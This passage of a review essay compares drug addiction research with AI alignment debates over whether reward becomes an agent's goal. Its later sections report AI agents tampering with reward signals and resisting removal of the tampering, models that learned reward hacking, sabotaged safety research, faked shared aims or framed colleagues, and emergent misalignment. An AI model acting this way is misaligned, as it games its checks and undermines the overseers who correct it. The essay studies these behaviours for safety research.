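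A model-free agent could also do well after such a move. It stores values for particular situations, so an inflated value attached to an army barracks would not affect choices in Ohio. Pisupati and colleagues' proposal fits as well, since a returning soldier could easily treat Vietnam as a separate situation that had ended. In the homeostatic model, the set point would also recover during abstinence. The study does, however, contradict the idea that heroin addiction usually leaves a compulsion that persists wherever the user goes.

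### Recovery without treatment

People addicted to drugs recover more often than is commonly thought. Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and note that many people who misuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. In 2011 Catalina Lopez-Quintero and others used a large survey of American adults to estimate how long recovery takes. They estimated that half of those who had been dependent on cocaine no longer met the criteria for dependence about five years after it began. For alcohol it took about 14 years, and for nicotine about 26.

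When people recover matters more for Redish's model than how many do. If each dose adds to the drug's value, someone who has been dependent for ten years should be less likely to stop in the next year than someone in their first year of dependence. In 2013 the psychologist Gene Heyman found instead that roughly the same proportion of those still dependent recovered each year, however long they had been dependent. Half of dependent cocaine users recovered within five years, which works out at about 13% of the remaining users each year. The rate should fall over time even if nobody's craving grows, because the people who find it easiest to stop do so first.

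The drug's value may still rise as people get older, but jobs, children and health problems could hide the rise by giving them more reasons to stop. The surveys also rely on memory, leave out people who have died, and can count someone as recovered who still uses the drug or has moved to another one.

Patients in treatment give the impression that people with addictions rarely stop, partly because they are an unrepresentative minority. In *Progressing from Simple to Multidimensional Models Towards a Biopsychosocial Framework of Addiction*, Regier (2026) reports that about 25% of people with a drug use disorder seek treatment. These people have more severe problems on average, and those who relapse are counted again when they return. Regier adds that people with addictions are more likely to have grown up with abuse or poverty and to lack stable work or housing. They may fail to stop because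 they have fewer alternatives to drug use, not because the drug's value has grown further.

Robinson and Berridge suggest that people who stop on their own may never have become strongly sensitized. This is consistent with the surveys, but it can't count as support for the theory unless researchers measure sensitization before they know who will recover.

### Paying people to abstain

Researchers can test whether alternative rewards reduce drug use by providing them. In 1994 Stephen Higgins and others randomly assigned 40 people dependent on cocaine to counselling with or without vouchers for goods. The first urine sample free of cocaine earned $2.50, each further one in a row earned $1.25 more than the last, and every third in a row earned a $10 bonus. A positive sample reset the payment to $2.50. Someone who passed all 36 tests over 12 weeks would earn $997.50. During 24 weeks of treatment,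 the patients offered vouchers stayed off cocaine for an average of 11.7 weeks in a row, compared with 6.0 weeks for the others.

Prizes also helped drug users abstain in a 2005 trial by Nancy Petry and others. In the trial, 415 users of cocaine or other stimulants at ordinary clinics received the usual care, and half could also draw for prizes when they gave clean urine samples. Of those who could win prizes, 18.7% abstained for the full 12 weeks, against 4.9% of the rest. The urine tests make these results more reliable than self-reports, but attendance may explain part of the difference, because prizes also kept people coming to the clinic and anyone who dropped out could not give a clean sample.

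Both results fit models, including Redish's, in which the drug competes with other rewards. They count against the idea that the drug's value has grown so large that no modest alternative can compete, at least in the people who responded. That might still be true of some of the more than four-fifths of the prize group who did not manage 12 weeks. Testing Redish's more specific prediction, that such payments work best early in a person's drug use, would require comparing people with shorter and longer histories of use.

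The benefit mostly fades when the payments end. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Meredith Ginley and others pooled 23 trials that tested people up to a year after treatment, and found that incentives raised the odds of abstinence by a factor of 1.22. If 30% of the comparison group were abstinent, that would mean about 34% of those offered incentives were too. Vouchers therefore seem to outweigh the desire for the drug while they last but do little to remove it. The participants had come for treatment, so many already wanted to stop, and the payments may have helped them act on that wish.

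### A drug that weakens the desire to drink

Semaglutide may affect the desire itself. It imitates GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after meals, and doctors prescribe it for diabetes and obesity. Some patients who took it for those conditions noticed that they had lost interest in alcohol.

Klausen, Justesen and colleagues ran the most informative randomized trial so far, reported in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (2026). They gave weekly injections of semaglutide or salt water to 108 people with obesity who were seeking help for their drinking, and offered all of them therapy. They counted a day as heavy drinking if a man drank at least 60 grams of alcohol or a woman at least 48.

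| Average change over 26 weeks | Semaglutide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days with heavy drinking (percentage points) | −41.1 | −26.4 |
| Craving for alcohol (scale of 0 to 30) | −9.2 | −6.1 |
| Marker of recent drinking in the blood (µmol/L) | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| Cigarettes per day (31 smokers) | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| Body weight (kg) | −11.2 | −2.2 |

Both groups started with about 17 heavy drinking days in 30. By the end, the semaglutide group was down to about five and the placebo group to about nine. The placebo group reported drinking little more than half as much as before, but the marker in their blood had not changed, so they probably overstated their improvement. The marker fell in the semaglutide group, which is good evidence that the drug did reduce drinking.

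It is less clear that semaglutide reduced drinking by reducing desire. The patients wore blindfolds and headphones during injections so that they could not tell whether they were getting semaglutide or placebo. But 57% of the semaglutide group felt nauseous, compared with 7% of the placebo group, so many must have guessed. Five people in the placebo group left the trial because they had obtained a prescription for semaglutide. Patients' expectations could have lowered the craving scores, and someone who feels sick may drink less without wanting alcohol any less.

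In a smaller trial, *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) gave low doses of semaglutide or a placebo to 48 people who were not trying to cut down. Those on semaglutide reported less craving and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they drank on as many days as before. In the laboratory, participants could earn money by waiting up to 50 minutes before starting on their favourite drink. Semaglutide did not affect how long they waited or whether they drank at all, but those who did drink consumed less. The laboratory measure of consumption comes from only 25 people, but if it is right, the drug made people stop sooner rather than making them less inclined to start, much as it makes people eat smaller meals.

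The remaining trials had mixed results. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* (Singh and Das, 2026) describes one in which semaglutide tablets reduced heavy drinking and everyday craving, but not the trial's main outcome, the craving that alcohol cues produced in the laboratory. *Do GLP-1 Receptor Agonists Alter Brain Responses to Reward-Related Cues?* reports an earlier trial in which a related drug, exenatide, weakened the response of the ventral striatum to alcohol cues but did not reduce heavy drinking overall. A weaker response to cues in a region central to 'wanting' was therefore not enough to change behaviour, although only 58 of the 127 participants completed that trial.

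Studies of health records cover many more people but are easier to misread. Singh and Das cite a Swedish study that linked semaglutide to fewer hospital stays for alcohol problems, and an American one that linked it to fewer new diagnoses and relapses. People who get semaglutide may be wealthier, see doctors more often or be making other changes to their health. Comparing them with people who start a different diabetes medicine can reduce this problem. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes* describes a study in which scores on a drinking questionnaire fell further in people who started GLP-1 drugs than in users of another type of diabetes drug. Doctors' reasons for choosing one medicine over the other could still affect that result.

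No trial has shown that the benefit lasts after people stop taking a GLP-1 drug. If drinking returned as soon as the drug wore off, that would suggest the drug had only suppressed the effect of alcohol's stored value without erasing the value itself. Researchers could also study people who do not drink at all in their first weeks on the drug. A model-free learner lowers the value of alcohol only after drinking it and finding it less rewarding, so if these people's craving still fell by more than on placebo, the drug would have to be acting on the desire more directly.

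## The argument over whether reward becomes an agent's goal

A patient who starts gambling while taking a dopamine agonist wants to gamble and shows no sign of wanting dopamine. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, disagree about whether a more capable learner would behave differently. Some expect it to learn that it is being trained with reward and then pursue reward itself. Others expect it to pursue the things that used to bring reward and to avoid anything that would change what it wants.

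### Agents that plan to get reward

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning how to act so as to "maximize a numerical reward signal". An agent that literally did this would have no reason to prefer earning reward to seizing control of the signal. Researchers use the term wireheading for cases where an agent acts on the source of its reward signal instead of doing the task its designer wanted. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) treats addictive drugs as the biological version of this problem.

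The purest example of such an agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner with unlimited computing power. It considers every computable explanation of its experience and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), a set of demonstrations of such agents, includes a grid with a tile that lets the agent replace every later reward with a number around 10 quadrillion, far more than it could earn by doing the intended task.

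An agent might only suspect that it could cheat in this way. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that alters what the agent observes so that it gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to the box's existence, and r its average reward if the box exists but it doesn't use it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) sets out the argument that choosing the box is worth at least P, while ignoring it is worth at most r × P + (1 − P). If r is 0.6 and P is 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 0.8, which doesn't settle what the agent will do. If P rises to 0.9, they are 0.9 and 0.64, so the agent will use the box. For this value of r, it will always do so once P exceeds about 0.71, and it can raise P by exploring.

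In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent could have a reason to interfere even without a special device. Suppose it gets reward when its camera sees a person smile. Its experience is equally consistent with the reward depending on the smile or on the image in the camera. The agent could find out which by gluing a photograph of a smiling face to the lens.

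The test can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. Suppose honest work earns an average of 0.5 per step, for a total of 5 at a discount factor of 0.9. The agent thinks there is a 10% chance that only the image matters. If so, the photograph earns 1 per step, for a total of 10. If not, the agent loses one step and returns to work, for a total of 4.5. Trying the photograph is therefore worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, slightly more than the 5 from honest work alone.

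If the photograph worked, the agent would have a reason to stop anyone from removing it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* compares this agent to a heroin addict whose addiction does not impair its thinking.

These arguments are convincing for the agents they describe, which already choose their plans by the reward they expect. Whether training with reward would produce such an agent is a separate question.

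### What reward reinforces

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward generally would not become an agent's goal. In one of his examples, a person eats pizza with friends. The taste produces reward, and the brain then has to work out which earlier thoughts and decisions led to it, a process called credit assignment. If the person had thought that it would be fun to see their friends, or that the pizza shop was nearby, those thoughts become more likely in similar situations, and the person grows keener on pizza and evenings out. The person would come to want reward itself mainly if they had been thinking about it, for example by looking forward to the activity in their reward circuits.

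Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts litter in a bin. During training, the robot's decisions depend on litter and bins, so it comes to care about them. It may later learn that the button changes its behaviour, but nothing has made it want the button. Turner compares the fear that it will want reward to a fear that a robot trained in a blue room will want blue walls.

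A reward optimizer, in Turner's terms, would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. Turner accepts that people have this preference to a small degree. If most people who weren't very hungry could have either the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza itself or a pizza that gave them no pleasure, they would probably take the pleasure. But pleasure may not be the same as the reward signal, so this choice is only indirect evidence.

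One reason to expect reward optimizers is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue it above all else. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always comes with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that is the only red object around, training equally favours wanting reward, wanting that object and wanting red things. Something other than selection for reward has to determine which of these the agent comes to want.

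### A drug on the other side of the world

Turner argues that if reward always became the goal, a learning algorithm could force anyone to become a drug addict. Suppose an agent can stay at home and collect a reward of 1 at every step, or travel for ten steps without reward and then take cocaine, which has a reward of 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at home is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. The cocaine is worth 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35, even if no reward follows it. Travelling would still be worth more than staying at home if the drug were 21 steps away.

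Some algorithms are certain to find this out. One of them, value iteration, keeps a table with a value for every state and repeatedly updates each value from those of neighbouring states. On the first sweep through the table, the state where the agent can take the drug gets a value of 100. On the second, the state one step away gets 90, and on the third, the next one gets 81. After ten sweeps, the value of being at home is 6.5 and does not yet reflect the drug. On the eleventh, it rises to 35, and the agent's best policy is to leave.

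But value iteration requires the reward in every state beforehand. An agent that uses the temporal-difference rule learns only from rewards it has received. If it has never taken cocaine, every step of the journey has a value of 0, so it stays at home. If it takes a step towards the drug only one time in ten, it will take ten in a row by chance about once in 10 billion attempts. Even then, value would spread back towards home by only one step per trip.

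Learning algorithms that don't know the rewards in advance can also be guaranteed to find the best policy, but typically only if they keep trying every action. People don't try every drug, and Turner points out that no agent in the real world could keep trying every action, because some would kill it.

An agent that can plan might know about cocaine without having tried it, for example from watching others. Whether it then seeks out the drug depends on how it scores doing so.

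| How the agent scores the trip | Trip | Staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the reward it expects to receive | 35 | 10 | Goes |
| By values learned from its own rewards | 0 | 10 | Stays |
| By its present goals, which it expects the drug to destroy | 0 | 10 | Stays |

In the last row, the agent knows exactly how much reward the drug would produce. But ten steps of travel followed by addiction would do nothing to advance its present goals, such as looking after its family.

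*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) makes a similar distinction using utility functions, which score how good outcomes are. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then, so it welcomes a change that raises its future scores. A "realistic" agent expects the change but judges it by its present utility function, so it has a reason to refuse. An "ignorant" agent also uses its present function but doesn't foresee the change. It could take a drug for a minor benefit and end up with different goals by accident.

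A designer could choose the realistic approach deliberately. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, proposes agents that use their current reward function to judge plans, which removes the incentive to tamper with that function. Turner expects many capable learners to behave like this without special design. A robot that cares about litter has a reason not to press its own button, because it can predict that pressing it would make it care about the button and leave the litter on the ground. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason.

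This defence works only if the agent acquires its goals and foresight before it encounters the drug. Turner recommends keeping the button away from an AI until the AI can predict what pressing it would do, just as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby.

### Agents that think about reward

In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay was about model-free policy-gradient methods. These methods adjust an agent's policy directly, making an action more likely if it led to more reward than usual. Critics object that such methods can still produce an agent that tracks reward.

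Suppose a network has to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network without memory learns to choose left. If training stops and the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left forever. A network that remembers its recent rewards, and has trained on many such switches, changes to the right lever after a few failures without further training.

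The second network has learned to use reward as information, which the simple account of reinforced actions does not predict. It is less clear that reward is its goal. It may be trying to find the rewarded lever, which in this task would produce the same behavior as seeking reward. To tell these goals apart, an experimenter would have to give the network a way to raise the recorded reward without finding that lever.

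Critics also point to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which simulates possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a network trained to predict who will win. Turner does not expect such a system to pursue reward, because it relies heavily on the network's learned scores. The critics answer that with enough simulation it would reach the end of each game and correct any errors in those scores. If it had learned to overvalue capturing pieces, for instance, a deeper search would reveal when a sacrifice wins.

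Each side is partly right. The more an agent searches, and the more directly it scores the results by reward, the less its learned preferences matter. But even with a perfect search, AlphaZero would still pursue wins on the board, because its model covers only the game, so its search can't include changing the computer memory that holds its score.

A further objection is that doing the task and getting the reward are rarely quite the same. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that could earn more reward by also passing faulty tests. Suppose an agent that simply does its task gets 98% of the available reward, while one that works out what the graders will reward gets all of it. In a simple model of training, each motive's influence is multiplied every round by the share of reward it earns, so the influence of reward-seeking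 relative to the other motive doubles about every 34 rounds. If reward-seeking starts with a thousandth of the other motive's influence, it catches up after about 340 rounds, but if it starts with none, it never gains any.

Turner's original argument assumed that an agent early in its training would not know about reward, and so would have almost no thoughts about it for training to strengthen. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner withdraws that argument for language models. These models learn to predict text in pretraining, before any reinforcement learning, and so they already have a concept of reward. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen any thoughts they have about it. Turner gives two other reasons to think reward-seeking more likely than in 2022. Models may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs seek reward, and anyone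 who wanted a model to seek reward could probably make it do so easily, perhaps just by telling it to.

Turner still predicts that ordinary training alone will not turn a system into a reward optimizer. The prediction would be wrong only if a system chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time in varied situations and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. Finding an unintended way to score well on a task would not be enough. In a review of the 2022 essay, Olli Järviniemi agrees with Turner that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, but considers some forms of reward-seeking very likely.

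Training on many different tasks may also favour reward-seeking, because the same motive helps in all of them. *Physics of RL* (2026) formalises this idea, which requires that what the agent learns in one task carries over to others. But *The behavioral selection model* points out that a mix of narrower motives could earn just as much reward. So could a desire for something in the distant future, if the agent sought reward now to keep its influence until then. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that this model leaves out how an agent might change its motives by reflecting on them, which is central to Turner's case for resistance.

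Turner's revision matters less for people, because children learn to love their friends and their dogs long before they hear that the brain has a reward system. However, people often hear about drugs before they try any, so they already have an idea of the drug that a desire could attach to.

### Desires that follow the credit

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Byrnes takes an intermediate position on agents that plan. The agent he describes can imagine an outcome but cannot query its reward function to find out how much reward the outcome would bring. It has to learn from past rewards which of its ideas about the world are desirable, and it uses these learned desires to judge its plans. If the agent expects a situation to be worth 10 and the reward turns out to be −5, the learning process makes whatever the agent was thinking about less desirable.

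An agent like this usually pursues particular things, such as food or company, rather than maximum reward. But it can also think about reward, and so come to desire it. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, in which the agent prefers more reward if all else is equal, from a strong drive, in which it wants only reward. Almost everyone seems to have something like the weak drive, but the strong one seems to be very rare.

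Byrnes gives several reasons why desires might attach to things other than the reward signal first. Credit may go mainly to thoughts that come just before an unexpected reward, which would rarely include thoughts about the reward signal. An idea that already predicts a reward also prevents later ideas from getting credit for it, as in blocking. Suppose a child has learned that sweets bring a reward of 1. Years later, she learns that the reward depends on certain signals in her brain. When she next eats a sweet, the prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0, so the new idea gets no credit and she still wants sweets rather than brain signals.

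This protection depends on the error reaching zero. If drugs cause an error that prediction can't cancel, as in Redish's model, each dose could make more of the user's thoughts desirable, including thoughts about the high. The experiments that found blocking with cocaine suggest this does not usually happen. Even with ordinary prediction errors, though, the first few doses would be enough to make the drug desirable.

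Byrnes also disagrees with any simple rule that agents protect their desires. People don't mind if they someday prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but they would be horrified to learn that they were going to stop loving their children. Whether an agent resists a change depends on what it wants and what it thinks about the change. Millidge's *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* similarly notes that hunger and other bodily needs change what people want throughout the day, with little resistance. Millidge thinks these shifts help prevent wireheading, since satisfaction soon fades, but suspects that many people would stop it from fading if they could.

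Learned desires can also conflict, because learning attaches them to ideas one at a time. A man who has stopped drinking may find the thought of a cold beer attractive and the thought of a relapse terrible, even though drinking the beer would be a relapse. His choice may depend on which thought comes to mind, whereas a planner with a single set of goals would reach the same answer either way.

### People with addictions as a model of misaligned AI

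Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner suggest that people with addictions could be a real example of the single-minded agents that alignment researchers worry about. Nadia Mir-Montazeri, who has worked as a doctor on a psychiatric ward, combines several patients into one called Dave. Dave started taking drugs, mostly heroin, at 14 and became homeless. He would return to his family in tears, sleep on the couch for a few nights, then disappear with their money and valuables.

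The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful. He lists five, and Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner find three of them in people with addictions: acquiring resources, improving their methods and preserving the goal they already have. People with addictions also deceive those whose help they need. Dave's family would not have let him in if they had expected him to steal, so he had a reason to convince them he had changed. The comparison explains this behaviour well, but people without addictions also commonly deceive others to get money or shelter.

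The claim about preserving the goal is weaker. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner themselves say that people with addictions probably don't preserve the goal intentionally, and attribute its preservation to the company of other users. They also say that recovery depends on the person wanting to stop. Someone who enters treatment is trying to get rid of a goal, whereas Bostrom's agent would protect its goal.

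They also suggest that people with advanced addictions increasingly resemble rational maximisers. Evidence from outside hospital does not support this. Many cocaine users abstained in exchange for modest vouchers, and few of the soldiers addicted in Vietnam became addicted again at home. Someone who plans in the morning to stay sober but drinks in the evening is also not maximising one consistent goal.

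Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner acknowledge other limits. Heavy drug use tends to damage people's thinking, which restricts how much harm they can do, but an AI would not necessarily be restricted in this way. Some researchers worry that an AI might pretend to share its trainers' goals so that they don't change it, and people with addictions do not usually face that kind of threat. Doctors can understand patients partly because they are human themselves, and their success with patients may make them too confident about predicting an AI.

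Addiction also differs from wireheading in what the person wants. A heroin user resembles an agent with a photograph over its camera in that he gets reward without the things reward evolved to promote. But he wants heroin, money to buy it and a quiet place to use it, and he may know nothing about dopamine. This fits Turner's view of how reward shapes desire better than it fits the idea that learners discover reward and pursue it for its own sake.

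### When a changed reward changes goals

Changing a reward function does not by itself change what an agent wants. If a tobacco company makes its cigarettes more rewarding, someone who never smokes is unaffected. A network that has stopped learning will also behave as before, unless it has already learned to respond to the rewards it gets. An agent that is still learning is affected only if it receives the new reward and assigns credit to something it can represent. Even then, as in the surge models, it gains a new goal only if a planner uses the learned value to judge outcomes.

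An agent that plans directly for expected reward is more vulnerable, because it only has to predict the new reward to pursue it. It can travel across the world for a drug it has never taken. Most people are not like this, although someone who tries a drug because friends have described the high resembles such an agent to some extent.

To resist, an agent has to foresee the change, judge it by its present goals and be able to avoid the reward. Its forecast also has to be roughly right. Suppose a man's present goals are worth 10 to him, he would lose all of that if he became addicted, and the pleasure of trying heroin is worth 2. If he puts the risk of addiction at 10%, he expects to lose 1 and gain 2, so he tries it. If he puts the risk at 30%, which is within the range that Robinson and Berridge estimate for people who try heroin, he expects to lose 3, so he refuses. Someone who first receives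 an opioid in hospital may not get to make this calculation.

Once a person has acquired the new desire, they can also use foresight to satisfy it. A woman who gambles compulsively may think about her savings one morning and ask a casino to ban her, then use the same foresight that evening to plan a trip to another casino.

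## Experiments with artificial agents and language models

Experimenters can set an artificial agent's reward function and return the agent to the state it was in before it first took a simulated drug, neither of which is possible with a person. They can also repeat the same training many times, changing one thing.

### Simulated addiction

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) added a drug to the video game Snake. The snake grows each time it eats, and the game ends if it hits a wall or itself. On their 8 × 8 grid, an ordinary seed gave 20 points and made the snake one cell longer. The strongest drug they tested gave 120 points and made the snake eight cells longer. This drug therefore gave more points at once, but only 15 for each cell of added length, compared with 20 for a seed.

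Agents trained with a drug scored lower than agents in a version where the drug did nothing. However, they ate only slightly more drugs than seeds, and the difference was not significant. According to the paper's formula, a drug on this grid is certain to cause addiction only if its reward is more than 55 times that of a seed, and the strongest drug's reward was six times that of a seed. Eating it may not have been a mistake, because an agent that usually crashes early benefits from taking 120 points immediately.

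Behzadan and colleagues start from Redish's model, but their drug simply gives a large immediate reward and a delayed cost, both of which the researchers built in. It lacks the dopamine surge in Redish's model that prediction cannot cancel. In training, the agents learned to play poorly, which the researchers partly attribute to the agents getting stuck in a mediocre strategy.

Prasad's simulations produced much stronger drug seeking. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), Prasad induced seven disorder-like patterns in agents that moved around small grids, changing one part of the training for each pattern. For anxiety, Prasad penalized the agent whenever its "appraisal" of how well it could cope fell, which happened when a threat came into view. For addiction, the agent received a bonus for standing on a "drug" tile. It could collect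 this bonus repeatedly but could collect the reward for reaching the goal only once.

With the two smaller bonuses, the agents spent at most 2% of their time on the tile. With the two larger bonuses, they spent 50% and 76% of their time there and gave up on the goal. Simple arithmetic predicts a sudden change like this. If the goal gives a reward of 1 and the tile gives 0.05 per step, forty steps on the tile give 2, ignoring discounting, so staying there is the better policy.

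Prasad accepts that the drug seeking was built in and is more interested in what happened when the bonus was removed. After further training without it, the agents spent no time on the tile, while agents that still received it spent 68% of their time there. Anxious agents recovered much less. After the penalty was removed, they took the previously penalised route only 20% of the time, because avoiding it kept them from learning that it had become harmless. Temporarily penalising the safe route raised this to 93%, and the improvement lasted after the new penalty had faded to zero.

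The addicted agents recovered quickly, whereas people with addictions often relapse long after they stop. An agent standing on the tile discovers at once that the bonus is gone, and nothing in the simulation preserves the old value or makes cues more attractive. These agents had learned an accurate value for a large reward. To test whether the drug was also a goal, Prasad could move the tile behind an unfamiliar obstacle and see whether the agents found a new way to reach it, as the rats in Singer's experiment did when they solved new puzzles for cocaine.

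### One reward that fits two goals

An agent can also learn an unintended goal even if its reward function never changes. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and others trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this failure "goal misgeneralization".

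During training, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level had always earned the same reward, as in Turner's example of the red object. The agent may not have represented the end as an outcome either, since a tendency to run right would have produced the same behaviour. Testing the agent on levels that end on the left would distinguish seeking the end from running right.

### Narrow rewards with broad effects

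Training a language model on a narrow task can change its behavior well beyond that task. Early in 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on thousands of examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

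Fine-tuning on examples is a form of imitation, so this result does not show what reward can do. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested reward separately by using reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's o3-mini on code, health, law and car maintenance. One automated grader rewarded inaccurate answers, and for comparison another rewarded accurate ones. The researchers then asked the models 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Models rewarded for inaccurate answers became increasingly malicious in many of these areas, especially if they had not had safety training.

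The grader gave each answer only a score, so the models had no malicious text to copy during this training. But they had already learned from human writing how malicious characters talk. In their written reasoning, some adopted a "bad boy" persona or called themselves "AntiGPT". In GPT-4o, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters. Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary model malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less malicious. Further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to completely suppress the malicious answers of a model fine-tuned on insecure code.

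In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported a similar effect from more realistic training. They gave a model documents that described reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's training programme that were open to such hacks. As the model learned to hack, it also became more willing to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to share its trainers' aims. In one test, it sabotaged safety research 12% of the time.

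Three measures reduced the broader misconduct: preventing the hacks, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The last, called inoculation prompting, reduced it by 75 to 90%, even though the model still hacked almost every time.

Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) reproduced this pattern with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with faulty tests that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to pass anyway. After training, they scored its misconduct on ten measures, including whether it would frame a human colleague when this would expand its own role. Five models that learned to hack had average scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Misconduct rose as hacking began and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. With an inoculation prompt, the models hacked but scored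 about the same as models that had not learned to hack.

The effect does not appear in every experiment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce the Anthropic result at the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* notes that they used two families of open models, and that all of the models learned to hack consistently. But misconduct was rare on every test except the one about framing a colleague, and inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit. Golechha agreed with a reader that such low rates and wide error bars make the inoculation result hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues also found that hacking on real coding tasks made a model more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but not generally malicious.

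### What inoculation reveals about reward

Inoculation prompting is a useful experiment because it changes only what a rewarded action means, by telling the model that a hack is permitted. The action and its reward stay the same, so the prompt should make little difference if the amount of reward determines how a model changes. MacDiarmid and others suggest that the model has learned from human text to associate cheating with being a bad agent, so rewarding it for cheating strengthens that whole character. If the prompt permits the hack, the model is following instructions, and the reward strengthens instruction-following instead. This fits Turner's claim that reward reinforces the thoughts that led to an action.

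A model can say that hacking is acceptable and still misbehave after it learns to hack. Jose and Stastny also trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as helpful to developers. The model then spoke well of hacking and defended it in debate, but after it learned to hack, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. When the documents instead linked hacking to particular ethical views that the model had not associated with it before, models that learned to hack adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create new associations more easily than override old ones.

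*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), as its title indicates, also traces the broad change to something the model had before the narrow training. The change is therefore better described as a new character or style than as a new goal. An agent with a goal should misbehave mainly when doing so serves that goal, but a malicious answer to a stray question achieves nothing. Researchers could test this with two versions of the colleague scenario, one where framing the colleague expands the model's role and one where it brings no benefit. A model with the goal of expanding its role would frame the colleague only in the first. Whether training produces a new character or a new goal matters in practice because agents in commercial use sometimes pursue a high score at the expense of the task.

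Misconduct can also increase without any training. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly told Gemma 3 27B that its answers were wrong. The model expressed more frustration, and the rate at which it looked at an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Its reward function and parameters had not changed, so a rise in rule-breaking does not by itself show that a model has acquired a new goal.

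Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained models in a maze of emoji, rewarding one symbol and punishing another. They used emoji with no obvious emotional meaning to avoid the associations that words like "cheating" have in human text. They then measured the pattern of internal activity that accompanied punishment and added it to the models during unrelated tasks, a method called steering. The steered models described themselves more negatively, refused more requests and kept retracing their steps in reasoning. Adding the reward pattern had the opposite effects.

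Even a nearly meaningless reward therefore strengthened a general representation of things going well or badly. The reward did not create this representation, which was already present before the maze training, and most of the effects also appeared when the researchers trained the models on examples instead of with reward. The experiment also does not show that the models came to want the rewarded symbol. To test that, researchers would have to offer the symbol outside the maze and see whether the models gave anything up to get it.

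### Gambling without a reward

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six language models play a simulated slot machine. Each game began with $100, and the model could stop at any time. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so a $10 bet returned $9 on average. When every bet was $10, the models went bankrupt in 0 to 3.1% of games, depending on the model. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5 to 72% of games.

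Larger bets make bankruptcy more likely even without any loss of control, so the researchers compared games in which the model always bet a set maximum with games in which it could bet any amount up to that maximum. Averaged over three models, the bankruptcy rate was still 7 to 45 percentage points higher when the model could choose its bet.

| How the stake was set | Games ending in bankruptcy |
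|---|---|
| Fixed at $70 | 2% |
| Model chose once, up to $70 | 5% |
| Model chose every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Model chose every round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

Being able to change the stake after a loss explains much of the gap between games with variable and fixed stakes. With a fixed stake, Llama usually stopped at its first loss, and in many games it never bet at all, which also explains part of the gap. In a second task, asking models to set their own profit target increased the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The models raised their target during play in nearly half of those games.

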